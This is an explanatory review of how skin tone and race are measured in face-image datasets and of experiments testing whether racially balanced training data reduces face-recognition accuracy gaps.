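Howard and colleagues compared photographs of each volunteer taken at the same facility, with different cameras and on different days. Measured skin lightness varied by an average of 38 points for each Black volunteer and 39 for each white volunteer, while the average difference between the two groups was only 13 points. The correlation between lightness in these photographs and colormeter readings of the volunteers' skin was 0.45. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers used one camera and corrected each picture against a neutral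 grey background. Software can therefore measure skin tone well in a studio, but most training images come from the web, where nobody controlled the camera or the light.

The typology angle also leaves out redness. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, point out that its inventors developed it for white skin and acknowledged the omission themselves. Skin of similar lightness can differ in hue: with age, for example, Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower, and white skin darker and redder. Thong and colleagues therefore recorded lightness together with the hue angle:

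hue = arctan(b\* / a\*)

If the cheek in the example has a\* of 10, its hue is arctan(15/10), or about 56°. Thong and colleagues counted skin above 55° as yellowish and skin below it as reddish, and set the boundary between light and dark at an L\* of 60.

They measured both lightness and hue in FFHQ, the 70,000 Flickr portraits used to train the StyleGAN face generator. Dark skin appeared in 34% of the portraits, but it was reddish in 29% and yellowish in only 5%, so measuring lightness alone would hide how few portraits showed dark, yellowish skin. In tests that changed skin colour, classifiers tended to rate people with redder skin as smiling more, a bias that a light-to-dark scale can't detect. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) also treats skin tone as a position in three-dimensional colour space, but obtains the values from a proprietary model.

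### When poor measurement points to race

Howard and colleagues ran a simulation to see what bad skin-tone data does to an analysis. They invented face-recognition scores for their volunteers, where a higher score means that two photographs of the same person look more alike to the program:

score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

Lightness was measured with the colormeter, and both age and lightness were in standardized units. Race had no effect on the scores. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of the volunteers and, for each sample, used a standard statistical procedure to choose, from a set that included race, the characteristics that best explained the scores.

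| Source of the lightness data | Analyses that selected lightness | Analyses that selected race |
|---|---|---|
| Colormeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from various cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

When lightness was measured from the photographs, nearly every analysis found an effect of race that was entirely due to lightness. The estimated effect of lightness also shrank from 0.01 to 0.003. This happened because a volunteer's race predicted their true skin tone better than a reading from an arbitrary photograph did, so the equation attributed the effect of lightness to race.

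A real study may therefore find race more important than skin tone only because it measured skin tone badly. Conversely, if errors come from another factor correlated with race, skin tone can wrongly appear to cause them when it is measured accurately and race is labelled poorly. Lightness affected errors in the simulation by design, so the simulation provides no evidence on whether skin tone causes errors in real systems.

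### The Monk scale and its raters

Human raters can allow for shadows and coloured light, which a simple formula can't. Many now use the Monk scale, ten shades that the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, which released it in 2022. Monk designed it to cover the range of skin tones across the Americas with few enough shades that raters can tell adjacent ones apart. The earlier Fitzpatrick types left many people out. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, cite a study in which the standard Fitzpatrick definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group.

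To test the new scale, the researchers used 1,515 photographs of 19 people, taken in good and bad light. Monk approved a reference shade for each person. Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated some of the pictures. Crowdworkers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then rated the full set, with five people per country rating each picture. The researchers had considered using dermatologists, but in a pilot some of them tried to estimate the tone of skin hidden under clothing, which is useful in a clinic but not for describing a photograph.

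Crowdworkers within a country largely agreed with one another, with agreement scores from 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The median of the pooled ratings from all five countries was within one shade of Monk's rating for 18 of the 19 people. But crowdworkers in different countries used the scale in systematically different ways. The photographers may have differed by country too. Those in India placed one person between shades 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose shades 5 to 7. That evidence is weak on its own, because only three of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The larger crowdworker study found regional differences both in the controlled photographs and in 86,809 faces from Open Images, a collection of everyday pictures.

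Schumann and colleagues recommend collecting ten ratings for each difficult picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. Averaging across regions makes the result less dependent on the rating habits of any one region. It can't show that the average is the correct tone, because the study compared the ratings with Monk's own judgement rather than with colormeter readings.

In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) examined how researchers collect skin tone ratings. Of 50 computer vision papers published from 2017 to 2022, only nine described the rating process, analysed disagreement between raters and reported how many people had each skin tone. Four papers used racial terms as skin tones, including one with the categories "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

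Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to rate up to six pictures each, marking the lightest and darkest skin tone that seemed plausible. They varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), the order of its colours (light to dark or the reverse), and whether the pictures showed faces or patches of diseased skin. Raters agreed more about faces than about patches, and agreement did not differ significantly between the two scales. Raters also tended to give narrower ranges when the colours started with the darkest, except when rating patches on the Fitzpatrick scale. The raters' own skin tone had no significant effect, but 78% of them were white, so the experiment was a poor test of that.

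Faces may have raised agreement among raters by giving clues to race. Raters who share assumptions about how dark a Black or white person should be will agree even if they misjudge the colour. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which the perceived race of grey-toned faces changed how light the faces looked to people. In the paper's own study, more than 1,500 people rated photographs of eight Black and white volunteers whose skin the researchers had measured with a colormeter. Raters corrected for some of the differences between cameras, but their ratings also shifted with the pictured person's race. Collecting more ratings from people with the same assumption would make such an error more consistent but not smaller.

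### Automatic raters

Recent systems try to combine the speed of software with a human rater's ability to allow for lighting. Their designers must first decide which colour to measure. Thong and colleagues chose apparent colour, the colour in the pixels, because that is what a vision model receives. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) aimed for true skin tone, the colour a person has regardless of the light. This choice can change how an error is explained. If a light-skinned person stands in deep shadow, a measure of apparent colour records dark skin, and a failure caused by the shadow is counted as a failure on dark skin.

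TrueSkin contains 7,299 images in six skin-tone classes, from "dark" to "pale". Six annotators judged each picture, and Lu kept those on which at least four agreed. Earlier attempts with scales of 10 and 36 shades had produced agreement on fewer than 30% of the samples. About three-quarters of the final images came from an image generator, which Lu used to fill out the rarer classes.

A model trained on TrueSkin classified 74% of the pictures correctly, compared with 25% for the typology angle and 40% to 49% for five general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text. Lighting explains many of the mistakes. In one picture, light from behind left a brown-skinned person in shadow, and the typology angle and all five general-purpose models classified the skin as dark. In another, strong reflections made tan skin look light, and every method but one classified it as light. The trained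 model had an advantage because its test pictures came from the same collection as its training pictures, and Lu had removed pictures on which the annotators disagreed.

Lu's scoring of the general-purpose models also shows how racial assumptions can enter a colour test. When a model answered with one word, Lu converted that word to one of the six classes. "Black" became "dark", "White" and "Caucasian" became "light", and "yellow" became "medium". A model that identified someone's race could therefore get credit for recognizing skin tone.

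In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained SkinToneNet, which uses the full Monk scale, on part of a collection of 42,313 images of 3,564 people, gathered from several existing face datasets. One annotator gave each person a single shade for all their pictures, following a ten-page guide that forbade guessing the shade from race. Two other annotators checked the shades of 1,000 people. The annotators chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time, but were within one shade 88% of the time.

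SkinToneNet came within one shade of the annotator's choice for about 90% of pictures of people who were not in its training data, averaged to give rarer tones more weight. Random guessing would be that close 28% of the time. SkinToneNet matched the exact shade about 45% of the time. On two outside collections, its within-one-shade accuracy fell to about 70%.

The model's exact accuracy was 90.5% when the same people appeared in both the training and test pictures, but only 35.6% on people left out of training. It had apparently learned to match individuals to their labels. The same overlap between training and test pictures may have inflated the near-perfect accuracy reported for earlier systems.

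SkinToneNet did better when given the whole picture than when given only the skin, for which its within-one-shade score was 76%. Matias and colleagues suggest that the surroundings help it estimate the lighting. Maps of the areas that influenced its predictions centred on the face and nearby skin, so the background is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the shape of a face also gives clues to race, and much of the training data for the darkest tones came from a single collection of African faces. The model could have learned to use facial features, or traces of that collection's cameras, instead of colour. Harsh shadows, overexposure and coloured light still cause errors. But it can rate far more pictures than human annotators could, and Matias and colleagues used it to audit several well-known face datasets.

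### Racial categories

Other researchers label each face with a race instead of measuring skin colour. Datasets often use the same few categories, such as Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether these categories mean the same thing in four datasets built for fairness research: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW.

One study trained a separate classifier on the racial labels in each of four datasets (BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW), so that each would learn how that dataset's annotators assigned race. All four classifiers then labelled the same faces. The datasets' definitions of race overlapped a good deal but were not interchangeable. On average, each classifier was less accurate on the other datasets than on its own, although the FairFace and LAOFIW classifiers did slightly better on RFW than on their own data. The drop was largest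 for the BFW classifier, from 90% to an average of 72%, and smallest in absolute terms for the LAOFIW classifier, from 81% to about 77%.

Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed only because each had seen a limited selection of faces. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. On average, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, despite having far less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules about race. However, the test doesn't fully separate the effects of rules and selection, because the three parts of a dataset share sources of photographs as well as a labelling process.

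The classifiers also tended to disagree about the race of the same people across different pictures. Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lowest for faces labelled White (0.62). Among people labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those with blond hair.

Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets reflected a narrow stereotype of who is Black. They collected pictures of eight ethnic groups and measured how much the classifiers agreed on each group.

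| Ethnic group | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The samples are small, but the contrast between Gambians and Ethiopians fits Khan and Fu's suspicion. It also fits both explanations of bias. The people who built the datasets may have had a fixed idea of what a Black person looks like, which would be an embedded norm, or the datasets may have contained few Ethiopians, which would be under-representation. The two can reinforce each other if a stereotype guides which faces people collect.

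Race as others perceive it, skin tone and self-identification are separate variables that suit different questions. Researchers need a controlled measurement of colour to find out whether a camera loses detail in dark skin. Perceived race is more useful for studying whether captions attach insults to a group, because the caption writer responds to how someone looks. To learn whether a product works for people who consider themselves members of a community, researchers have to ask people how they identify.

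A poor choice of racial categories can also make a remedy look less effective than it is. Suppose a developer doubles the number of faces labelled "Black" in a training set, but annotators rarely apply that label to Ethiopians. The set gains hardly any Ethiopian faces. If the model still fails on Ethiopians, the developer may conclude that a shortage of images wasn't the problem, even though the set still has too few Ethiopian faces.

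## Who appears in the image collections that models learn from?

Researchers built many of the large face collections from pictures of famous people, which are plentiful on the web and come with names attached. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, had about ten million images of 100,000 people. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the collection's creators wrote that it covered "all the major races in the world", which they listed as Caucasian, Mongoloid and Negroid.

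A collection can include a racial group but have few pictures of it. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) divided three widely used training sets into four racial categories. White faces, which the paper calls Caucasian, made up 76.3% of MS-Celeb-1M, 74.2% of VGGFace2 and 84.5% of CASIA-WebFace, while Indian faces made up between 1.6% and 4.0%. *VGGFace2* (2017) notes that its collection has more Chinese and Indian faces than its predecessor, but that the mix of people who become celebrities still limits its ethnic balance. The shortage of images is therefore partly cultural in origin.

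How researchers assign race also affects such counts. Wang and colleagues built a test collection, RFW, with equal numbers from the four groups. They chose Asian and Indian people by recorded nationality, but used Face++'s software to identify white and African people by appearance. They kept a person only if the software assigned most of that person's pictures to the same race, and checked some uncertain cases by hand. This procedure mixes two definitions of race and leaves out people whose appearance doesn't fit one category.

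Counts by race and by skin tone can differ for the same pictures. Wang and colleagues classed 66.0% of the IJB-A benchmark as Caucasian, while Buolamwini and Gebru classed 79.6% of the people in it as lighter-skinned.

Matias and colleagues used SkinToneNet, their classifier for the ten-shade Monk scale, to audit eight face collections, including CelebA, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. Shades 6 to 10, the darker half of the scale, were scarce in almost all of them. Even FairFace and FACET, both designed with fairness in mind, had few such faces.

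The general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares. SkinToneNet can easily be wrong by one shade, which is enough to move a face from shade 6 to shade 5. Its training data also included pictures from three of the audited collections. The software that located faces failed on some images, and if it failed more often on dark skin, the audit would exaggerate the shortage of dark-skinned faces.

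### Collections built to be balanced

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* to include similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. They first estimated the racial mix of each country's pictures from 7,125 random faces in a public collection of Flickr photographs. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped taking any from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. The finished dataset has 108,501 images.

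Three crowdworkers judged the race, gender and age of each face. Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted an answer if at least two of the three agreed on it. If all three disagreed, another three people judged the face, and the researchers discarded it if those three also disagreed. The researchers then trained a model on these first labels, used it to help find likely mistakes, and checked those by hand.

FairFace's creators had planned to include Native Americans and Pacific Islanders but dropped both categories after finding very few examples, so the dataset is balanced only across the remaining groups. The way they chose countries may also have linked race to location. If most of the non-white faces collected later came from outside the United States and Europe, those photos may differ from the photos of white faces in camera and setting as well as race.

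FairFace's equal racial shares didn't produce an even spread of skin tones. Black and Indian people make up two of its seven groups, yet Matias and colleagues found few faces at shade 6 or darker. Many people in those groups may have lighter skin than the categories suggest, or bright photographs and classifier errors may have caused dark skin to be recorded as lighter. Even a small share of a large dataset can be useful, though, and FairFace was one of the two main sources of pictures at shades 7 to 10 for training SkinToneNet.

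Wang and Deng (2019) introduced two larger collections for face recognition in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, with about 7,000 people from each of four racial groups. BUPT-Globalface has two million images of 38,000 celebrities, in racial proportions close to those of the world's population. Wang and Deng drew mainly on MS-Celeb-1M but found only about 2,000 Indian and 5,000 Asian people there, so they searched Google for more.

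Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M after critics found that it included non-celebrities who needed an online presence for their work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that researchers continued to use it, including to build RFW and the BUPT collections. Some of the main datasets for studying racial fairness therefore contain pictures of people who never agreed to be in them.

### Counting faces on the web

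Image generators and models that match pictures with text often learn from far larger collections of images and captions gathered from across the web. LAION-5B contains billions of these pairs, with the images stored as links. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled 1,004,277 links from the English and multilingual parts of the version released in 2024 after a safety review. They could retrieve 464,161 of the images, in which face-detection software found 79,902 faces at least 48 pixels wide and high.

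Two classifiers, FairFace (trained on the dataset of the same name) and DeepFace, then estimated each person's race, gender and age. In both sets of estimates, 50–60% of people were white, and Black, Indian and Latino people had less than an equal share. The estimates differed for smaller groups, with FairFace classifying more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. The multilingual part was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part, so collecting captions in more languages had done little to change the racial mix of the people pictured.

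Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculated a sampling error of at most about half a percentage point, but classification errors are probably much larger. For example, FairFace classified 57–61% of the people as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male.

The FairFace classifier's errors also make some of the racial shares doubtful. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their model on pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests, it correctly identified 92.8% of white faces but only 63.9% of non-white faces, and for Latino faces the figure was 24.7%. A low count of Latino people in LAION-5B could therefore be partly due to the classifier's errors.

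The white majority is harder to explain away. Suppose that FairFace labels 55% of faces white and makes errors at the rates found in those tests. If it mistook every misclassified non-white face for a white one, the true white share, w, would satisfy

0.928w + 0.361(1 − w) = 0.55

This gives a white share of 33%, still twice what it would be if all six groups had equal shares. If none of the misclassified non-white faces were labelled white, the true share would be 0.55/0.928, or 59%.

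The table compares the main counts. The last column includes missing pictures as well as unclassified people, because either can distort a share.

| Dataset and year | Measure and source | Shares | Unclassified or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, 2014 | Four racial categories (Wang and colleagues) | Caucasian 84.5%, African 11.3%, Asian 2.6%, Indian 1.6% | No separate category |
| MS-Celeb-1M, 2016 | Four racial categories (Wang and colleagues) | Caucasian 76.3%, African 14.5%, Asian 6.6%, Indian 2.6% | No separate category |
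| VGGFace2, 2017 | Four racial categories (Wang and colleagues) | Caucasian 74.2%, African 15.8%, Asian 6.0%, Indian 4.0% | No separate category |
| CelebA, 2015, and VGGFace2, 2017 | Monk shade estimated by software (Matias and colleagues) | Few faces at shades 6–10 | Some undetected faces |
| FairFace, 2019 | Race perceived by crowdworkers (Kärkkäinen and Joo) | Seven roughly equal groups | Faces without majority agreement discarded |
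| BUPT-Balancedface, 2019 | Nationality and software estimates of race (Wang and Deng) | About 7,000 people in each of four groups | No separate category |
| LAION-5B, 2022 (2024 version) | Race estimated by two classifiers (Dominguez-Catena and colleagues) | White 50–60% | 54% of sampled links not retrieved; small faces discarded |

### Equal to what?

Whether a group is under-represented depends on the target share. African faces made up 14.5% of MS-Celeb-1M. If the target is an equal share among four groups, or 25%, the dataset falls 10.5 percentage points short. If the target is an equal share among seven groups, the number FairFace uses, it drops to 14.3%, and the dataset meets it almost exactly. The 14.5% share would also match the population of a country where one person in seven is Black.

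The choice of target matters less for Asian and Indian people, who fall far short under both equal shares and world population shares. Together they made up 9.2% of MS-Celeb-1M. Equal shares for four groups would give them 50%, and Wang and Deng report that East Asia and India have 44% of the world's population. Wang and Deng's BUPT-Balancedface collection equalizes the groups, while their BUPT-Globalface collection follows world population shares.

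Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared LAION-5B with equal shares for each group, but acknowledge that no mix is best for every purpose. In a test set, equal numbers from each group let researchers estimate each group's error rate with similar precision. For a product used in one country, that country's population is a natural target for estimating how often users will encounter errors. But training data that mirrors a population can contain too few examples of a minority, as Rolf and colleagues' formula implied.

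A group's percentage of a dataset also doesn't show how many pictures of that group it contains. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, compared BUPT-Balancedface with MS1MV3, a version of MS-Celeb-1M with about five million images. If 14.5% of those images show African people, MS1MV3 has about 725,000 such pictures, more than twice the roughly 300,000 in BUPT-Balancedface. A 2.6% share for Indian people gives about 130,000 pictures, fewer than half the roughly 300,000 in BUPT-Balancedface. Switching from MS1MV3 to the balanced dataset would therefore provide more pictures of Indian people but fewer of African people.

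### People, pictures and variety

A group's share of a collection also depends on whether researchers count people or images. VGGFace2 has 3.31 million images of 9,131 people, with 80 to 843 images per person. Suppose a collection has 800 images of each of ten white celebrities and 80 of each of 90 Black celebrities. Black people would make up 90% of the individuals but only 47% of the images.

A face recognition model needs pictures of many different people to learn what distinguishes one face from another, and several pictures of each person to learn what stays the same when the lighting or pose changes. Adding 1,000 pictures of one Indian actor would raise the Indian share of the images but teach the model little about telling other Indian people apart.

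Image quality can differ between racial groups even when a dataset has equal numbers of people and pictures from each. Kolla and Savadamuthu ran an automatic quality scorer on BUPT-Balancedface. African faces had the highest average score, 71.6, and Asian faces the lowest, 66.6, with white and Indian faces at about 69. The researchers caution that the scorer may itself be biased, which could explain part of the difference.

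Age can also be unevenly distributed within racial groups. In LAION-5B, the FairFace classifier identified relatively few people over 60 in most groups and few very young children in the Asian, Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern groups, while White infants were relatively common. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) combined the ages in the FairFace dataset into five broad bands and found an imbalance across race and age, even though the dataset was built for balance.

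The source of the pictures limits variety in other ways. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that many pictures of public figures are taken by professional photographers in a narrow range of situations, and that actors may be more attractive than most people. Searching the web for a phrase such as "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces. A developer who used such searches to meet a racial quota could correct the number of faces from each group while adding an embedded cultural norm to the data.

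Researchers can check for some of these differences. For RFW, Wang and colleagues used Face++ to compare age, gender and head position across the four racial groups and found similar distributions. This similarity makes comparisons between the groups more convincing, but the check did not cover features such as clothing and background.

### Testing models from the outside

These counts show that many public datasets under-represent some groups, but not that the shortage caused a particular model's error. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite earlier work on facial expression recognition in which demographic imbalance had only modest effects, while associations between groups and expressions strongly influenced the model's predictions. Developers of leading commercial models also mostly keep their training data secret. Kärkkäinen and Joo suggest that unbalanced data probably caused the gaps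 in commercial gender classifiers, but their evidence came from models they trained themselves.

Outsiders can still test a closed model on pictures whose subjects and conditions they know. Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, for this purpose in 2025, and *Nature* published the research behind it. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people, all of whom gave consent and were paid at least their country's minimum wage. If someone later withdraws, as all participants may, Sony removes their pictures and tells users to delete the old version of the dataset.

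The people pictured reported their own ancestry, pronouns, age and natural skin tone, as well as how their skin tone appeared in the photograph. Each image comes with details of the camera, the setting and the person's pose and hairstyle. If a model does worse on one ancestry group, researchers can check whether the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of images, such as dim pictures or those showing a particular hairstyle.

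Sony's team tested models on nine tasks, including detecting faces, verifying identity and answering questions about pictures. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team found many biases that earlier research had not documented.

FHIBE isn't fully balanced either. Sony aimed for similar numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older and lighter-skinned people. It excluded children for privacy reasons, as well as residents of mainland China and four US states. Participants also had to pass a short English test. Even an exact split would have left only about 40 people in each group. If a model failed on 10% of the people in one group, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

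Sony prohibits using FHIBE to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. At $30 an image, a consent-based collection the size of BUPT-Balancedface would cost about $39 million before those other expenses.

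## Does racially balanced training data remove the accuracy gap?

If a shortage of training images causes an accuracy gap, giving each racial group an equal share of the data should shrink it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in face recognition. Equal shares usually narrow the gap, but they haven't closed it on their own.

Wang and Deng trained the same network separately on two of their datasets: BUPT-Globalface, whose racial shares follow the world population, and BUPT-Balancedface, which has equal shares of each race. They tested both versions on pairs of photographs from RFW. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the model correctly judges to show the same person or different people.

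They repeated the comparison with three training methods, all of which teach a network to name the people in its training set. Softmax, the standard method, rewards only the right name. CosFace and ArcFace also require a margin, a minimum separation between one person's embeddings and everyone else's.

| Training method | World shares: white / African accuracy | Gap | Equal shares: white / African accuracy | Gap |
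|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.62% / 89.98% | 5.64 | 94.18% / 91.42% | 2.76 |
| CosFace | 96.63% / 92.17% | 4.46 | 95.12% / 92.93% | 2.19 |
| ArcFace | 97.37% / 93.87% | 3.50 | 96.18% / 93.98% | 2.20 |

Training on racially balanced data removed 51% of the accuracy gap with softmax and CosFace and 37% with ArcFace. Much of this reduction came from lower accuracy on white faces. With ArcFace, accuracy on African faces rose by 0.11 percentage points, while accuracy on white faces fell by 1.19. The balanced dataset is also smaller, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as its racial mix.

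In a second experiment, Wang and Deng kept the training set at 12,000 celebrities drawn from BUPT-Globalface and raised the white share from 40% to 70%, dividing the rest equally among the other three groups. The accuracy gap between white and African faces grew from 5.5 to 7.7 points, while average accuracy hardly changed. So a group's share affects its accuracy, but most of the gap was already there when white people made up 40% of the set and African people 20%.

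### Eighty-nine racial mixes

An equal split among four racial groups may not be the fairest training mix. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, compared 89 training sets with different racial mixes, all drawn from BUPT-Balancedface. Each set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures per person. One set was split equally among the four groups, and the others ranged from slightly unequal splits to only one group.

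They measured racial bias as the variance of the model's accuracy across the four groups in RFW:

variance = average of (group's accuracy − mean accuracy)²

A variance of zero means the model is equally accurate on every group. The table shows six of the mixes, all with ArcFace. Shares are listed in the order African, Asian, white, Indian.

| Training shares (%) | African | Asian | White | Indian | Mean | Variance |
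|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 71.68% | 71.70% | 80.68% | 75.25% | 74.83% | 13.53 |
| 30 / 23.3 / 23.3 / 23.3 | 73.00% | 71.77% | 79.32% | 75.15% | 74.81% | 8.24 |
| 60 / 13.3 / 13.3 / 13.3 | 75.97% | 72.05% | 80.73% | 75.82% | 76.14% | 9.49 |
| 13.3 / 60 / 13.3 / 13.3 | 68.78% | 69.87% | 76.97% | 72.32% | 71.98% | 9.92 |
| 13.3 / 13.3 / 60 / 13.3 | 70.78% | 72.17% | 82.45% | 75.57% | 75.24% | 20.35 |
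| 25 / 75 / 0 / 0 | 71.52% | 70.15% | 72.05% | 70.43% | 71.04% | 0.60 |

The main result, in the second row, is that raising the African share from 25% to 30% and cutting each of the others to 23.3% lowered the variance from 13.53 to 8.24, with almost no change in mean accuracy. Variance exaggerates this improvement because it squares the differences. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups fell only from 9.0 to 7.6 points.

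The evidence for the exact figure of 30% is also weak. A mix that differed by about 84 people in 5,000 had a variance of 12.16. Gwilliam and colleagues report no margins of error for the mixes, so random differences between training runs could account for much of the drop. When they repeated the experiment with a second model, VGGFace2 (named after the dataset), the 30% mix did no better than equal quarters (10.98 against 10.93).

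The results from the 60% African mix are more convincing. The mix lowered the variance to 9.49 with ArcFace and 7.18 with the second model, and raised mean accuracy for both. With ArcFace, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on African faces and didn't fall for any group, although the white share of the training data had almost halved. This fits Rolf and colleagues' formula, in which examples from one group can also improve a model's accuracy on another.

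Reducing the variance in accuracy between groups can leave every group worse off. Training on 25% African and 75% Asian people gave the lowest variance, 0.60, but only because accuracy fell by almost nine points on white faces and almost five on Indian faces. Accuracy on African and Asian faces also fell slightly.

In every training mix that included all four groups, the ArcFace model was most accurate on white faces, even when white people made up only 13.3% of the training set. In that mix, the other groups were not under-represented relative to white people.

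### When each group has its own model

Gwilliam and colleagues trained each model on about 7,000 people from a single group, to remove any competition between groups. They then tested each model on pictures from all four groups. The results are averages of five training runs with ArcFace.

| Trained only on | African faces | Asian faces | White faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African people | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
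| Asian people | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| White people | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian people | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Even with a separate model trained on each group, accuracy ranged from 71.8% for Asian people to 89.1% for white people. The model trained only on Asian people also recognized Asian people less accurately than the models trained only on white or only on African people did. More pictures of the same kind would do little to fix this. In the mixed experiments, accuracy on Asian faces fell from 71.70% to 69.87% as the Asian share of the training data rose from 25% to 60%.

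The images themselves are the most likely cause of the accuracy gap. The Asian images had the lowest average quality score, and Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training images than in the test images, while African and white faces were about the same size in both. A model could therefore train on plenty of Asian faces and still be poorly prepared for those in the test.

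Face size can't explain the whole gap. Training on a set split evenly between African and white people, with matching face sizes, still gave 76.4% accuracy on African faces and 83.7% on white faces. The RFW test may also contribute to the gap. Its pairs are deliberately difficult, and if the African pairs are harder than the white ones, a gap would appear even with well-chosen training data.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of increasing a group's share of the training data. They started with 2,500 people per group and ten pictures of each person, then added 12,500 pictures of one group, either five more of each person already in that group or ten each of 1,250 new people. Extra pictures of the same people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison. With only ten pictures per person, the model may have had more to learn about how one face changes between photographs than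 about how faces differ between people.

### Equal shares from another collection

The gap also persists in data from a different source. In *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020) cut the VGGFace2 collection to 1,000 people with 100 pictures each, balanced by race and gender. Across three training methods, accuracy was 5.7 to 9.8 points higher on white faces than on African faces, with an average gap of about eight points.

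Balancing by deletion throws away useful pictures. Other results from Yucer and colleagues let us compare the full VGGFace2 collection, which is mostly white, with a balanced selection of 300 people per race. Both used ArcFace.

| Training data | African error | White error | Gap in points | African error ÷ white error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 10.55% | 5.29% | 5.26 | 2.0 |
| Balanced selection | 19.09% | 13.14% | 5.95 | 1.5 |

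Balancing made the gap slightly larger when measured as the difference between error rates, but smaller when measured as their ratio. The error rate for African people was about half as high with the unbalanced collection as with the balanced one.

Artificial pictures can balance a collection without deleting anything. Yucer and colleagues used CycleGAN, a program that translates pictures from one category to another, to make versions of each person's photographs with the typical features of other racial groups. They hoped the recognition model would then stop relying on those features to tell people apart. Adding altered pictures of the non-white people to the full collection reduced the spread in accuracy across groups, measured by standard deviation, from 2.91 to 2.45 points. Accuracy rose by 0.65 points on African faces but fell by 0.99 on white faces and 0.71 on Indian faces.

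The method has to change a face's apparent race without changing the features that identify the person, and these goals conflict. A race classifier assigned only 49% of the altered pictures to the intended group. When Yucer and colleagues trained CycleGAN for longer to raise that figure, it began to change those features, and face recognition got worse. Altering a picture of a white man also adds no new African person to the data, so this is a weaker test of under-representation than collecting real photographs.

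### What happened with gender

Some of the most complete experiments on the demographic makeup of training data vary gender, not race. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews work in which Albiero and colleagues trained a network on five sets of pictures, ranging from all female to all male. Each set had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images. The researchers then tested the network on police-style portraits with controlled lighting.

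| Training set | White women | White men | African American women | African American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All female | 97.71% | 90.91% | 98.35% | 94.79% |
| 75% female | 97.57% | 98.59% | 98.85% | 99.43% |
| Half and half | 97.45% | 99.24% | 98.44% | 99.72% |
| 25% female | 96.51% | 99.21% | 98.58% | 99.78% |
| All male | 94.94% | 99.50% | 97.88% | 99.81% |

Leaving a group out of the training set entirely reduced accuracy on that group far more than under-representing it did. Accuracy on white men rose by 7.7 points when the male share of the training set went from zero to a quarter, and by less than one more point when it went from a quarter to 100%. But accuracy on white women was lower with an all-female training set (97.71%) than accuracy on white men with a set that was only a quarter male (98.59%). Albiero and colleagues later traced part of women's disadvantage to hairstyles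 that cover more of the face.

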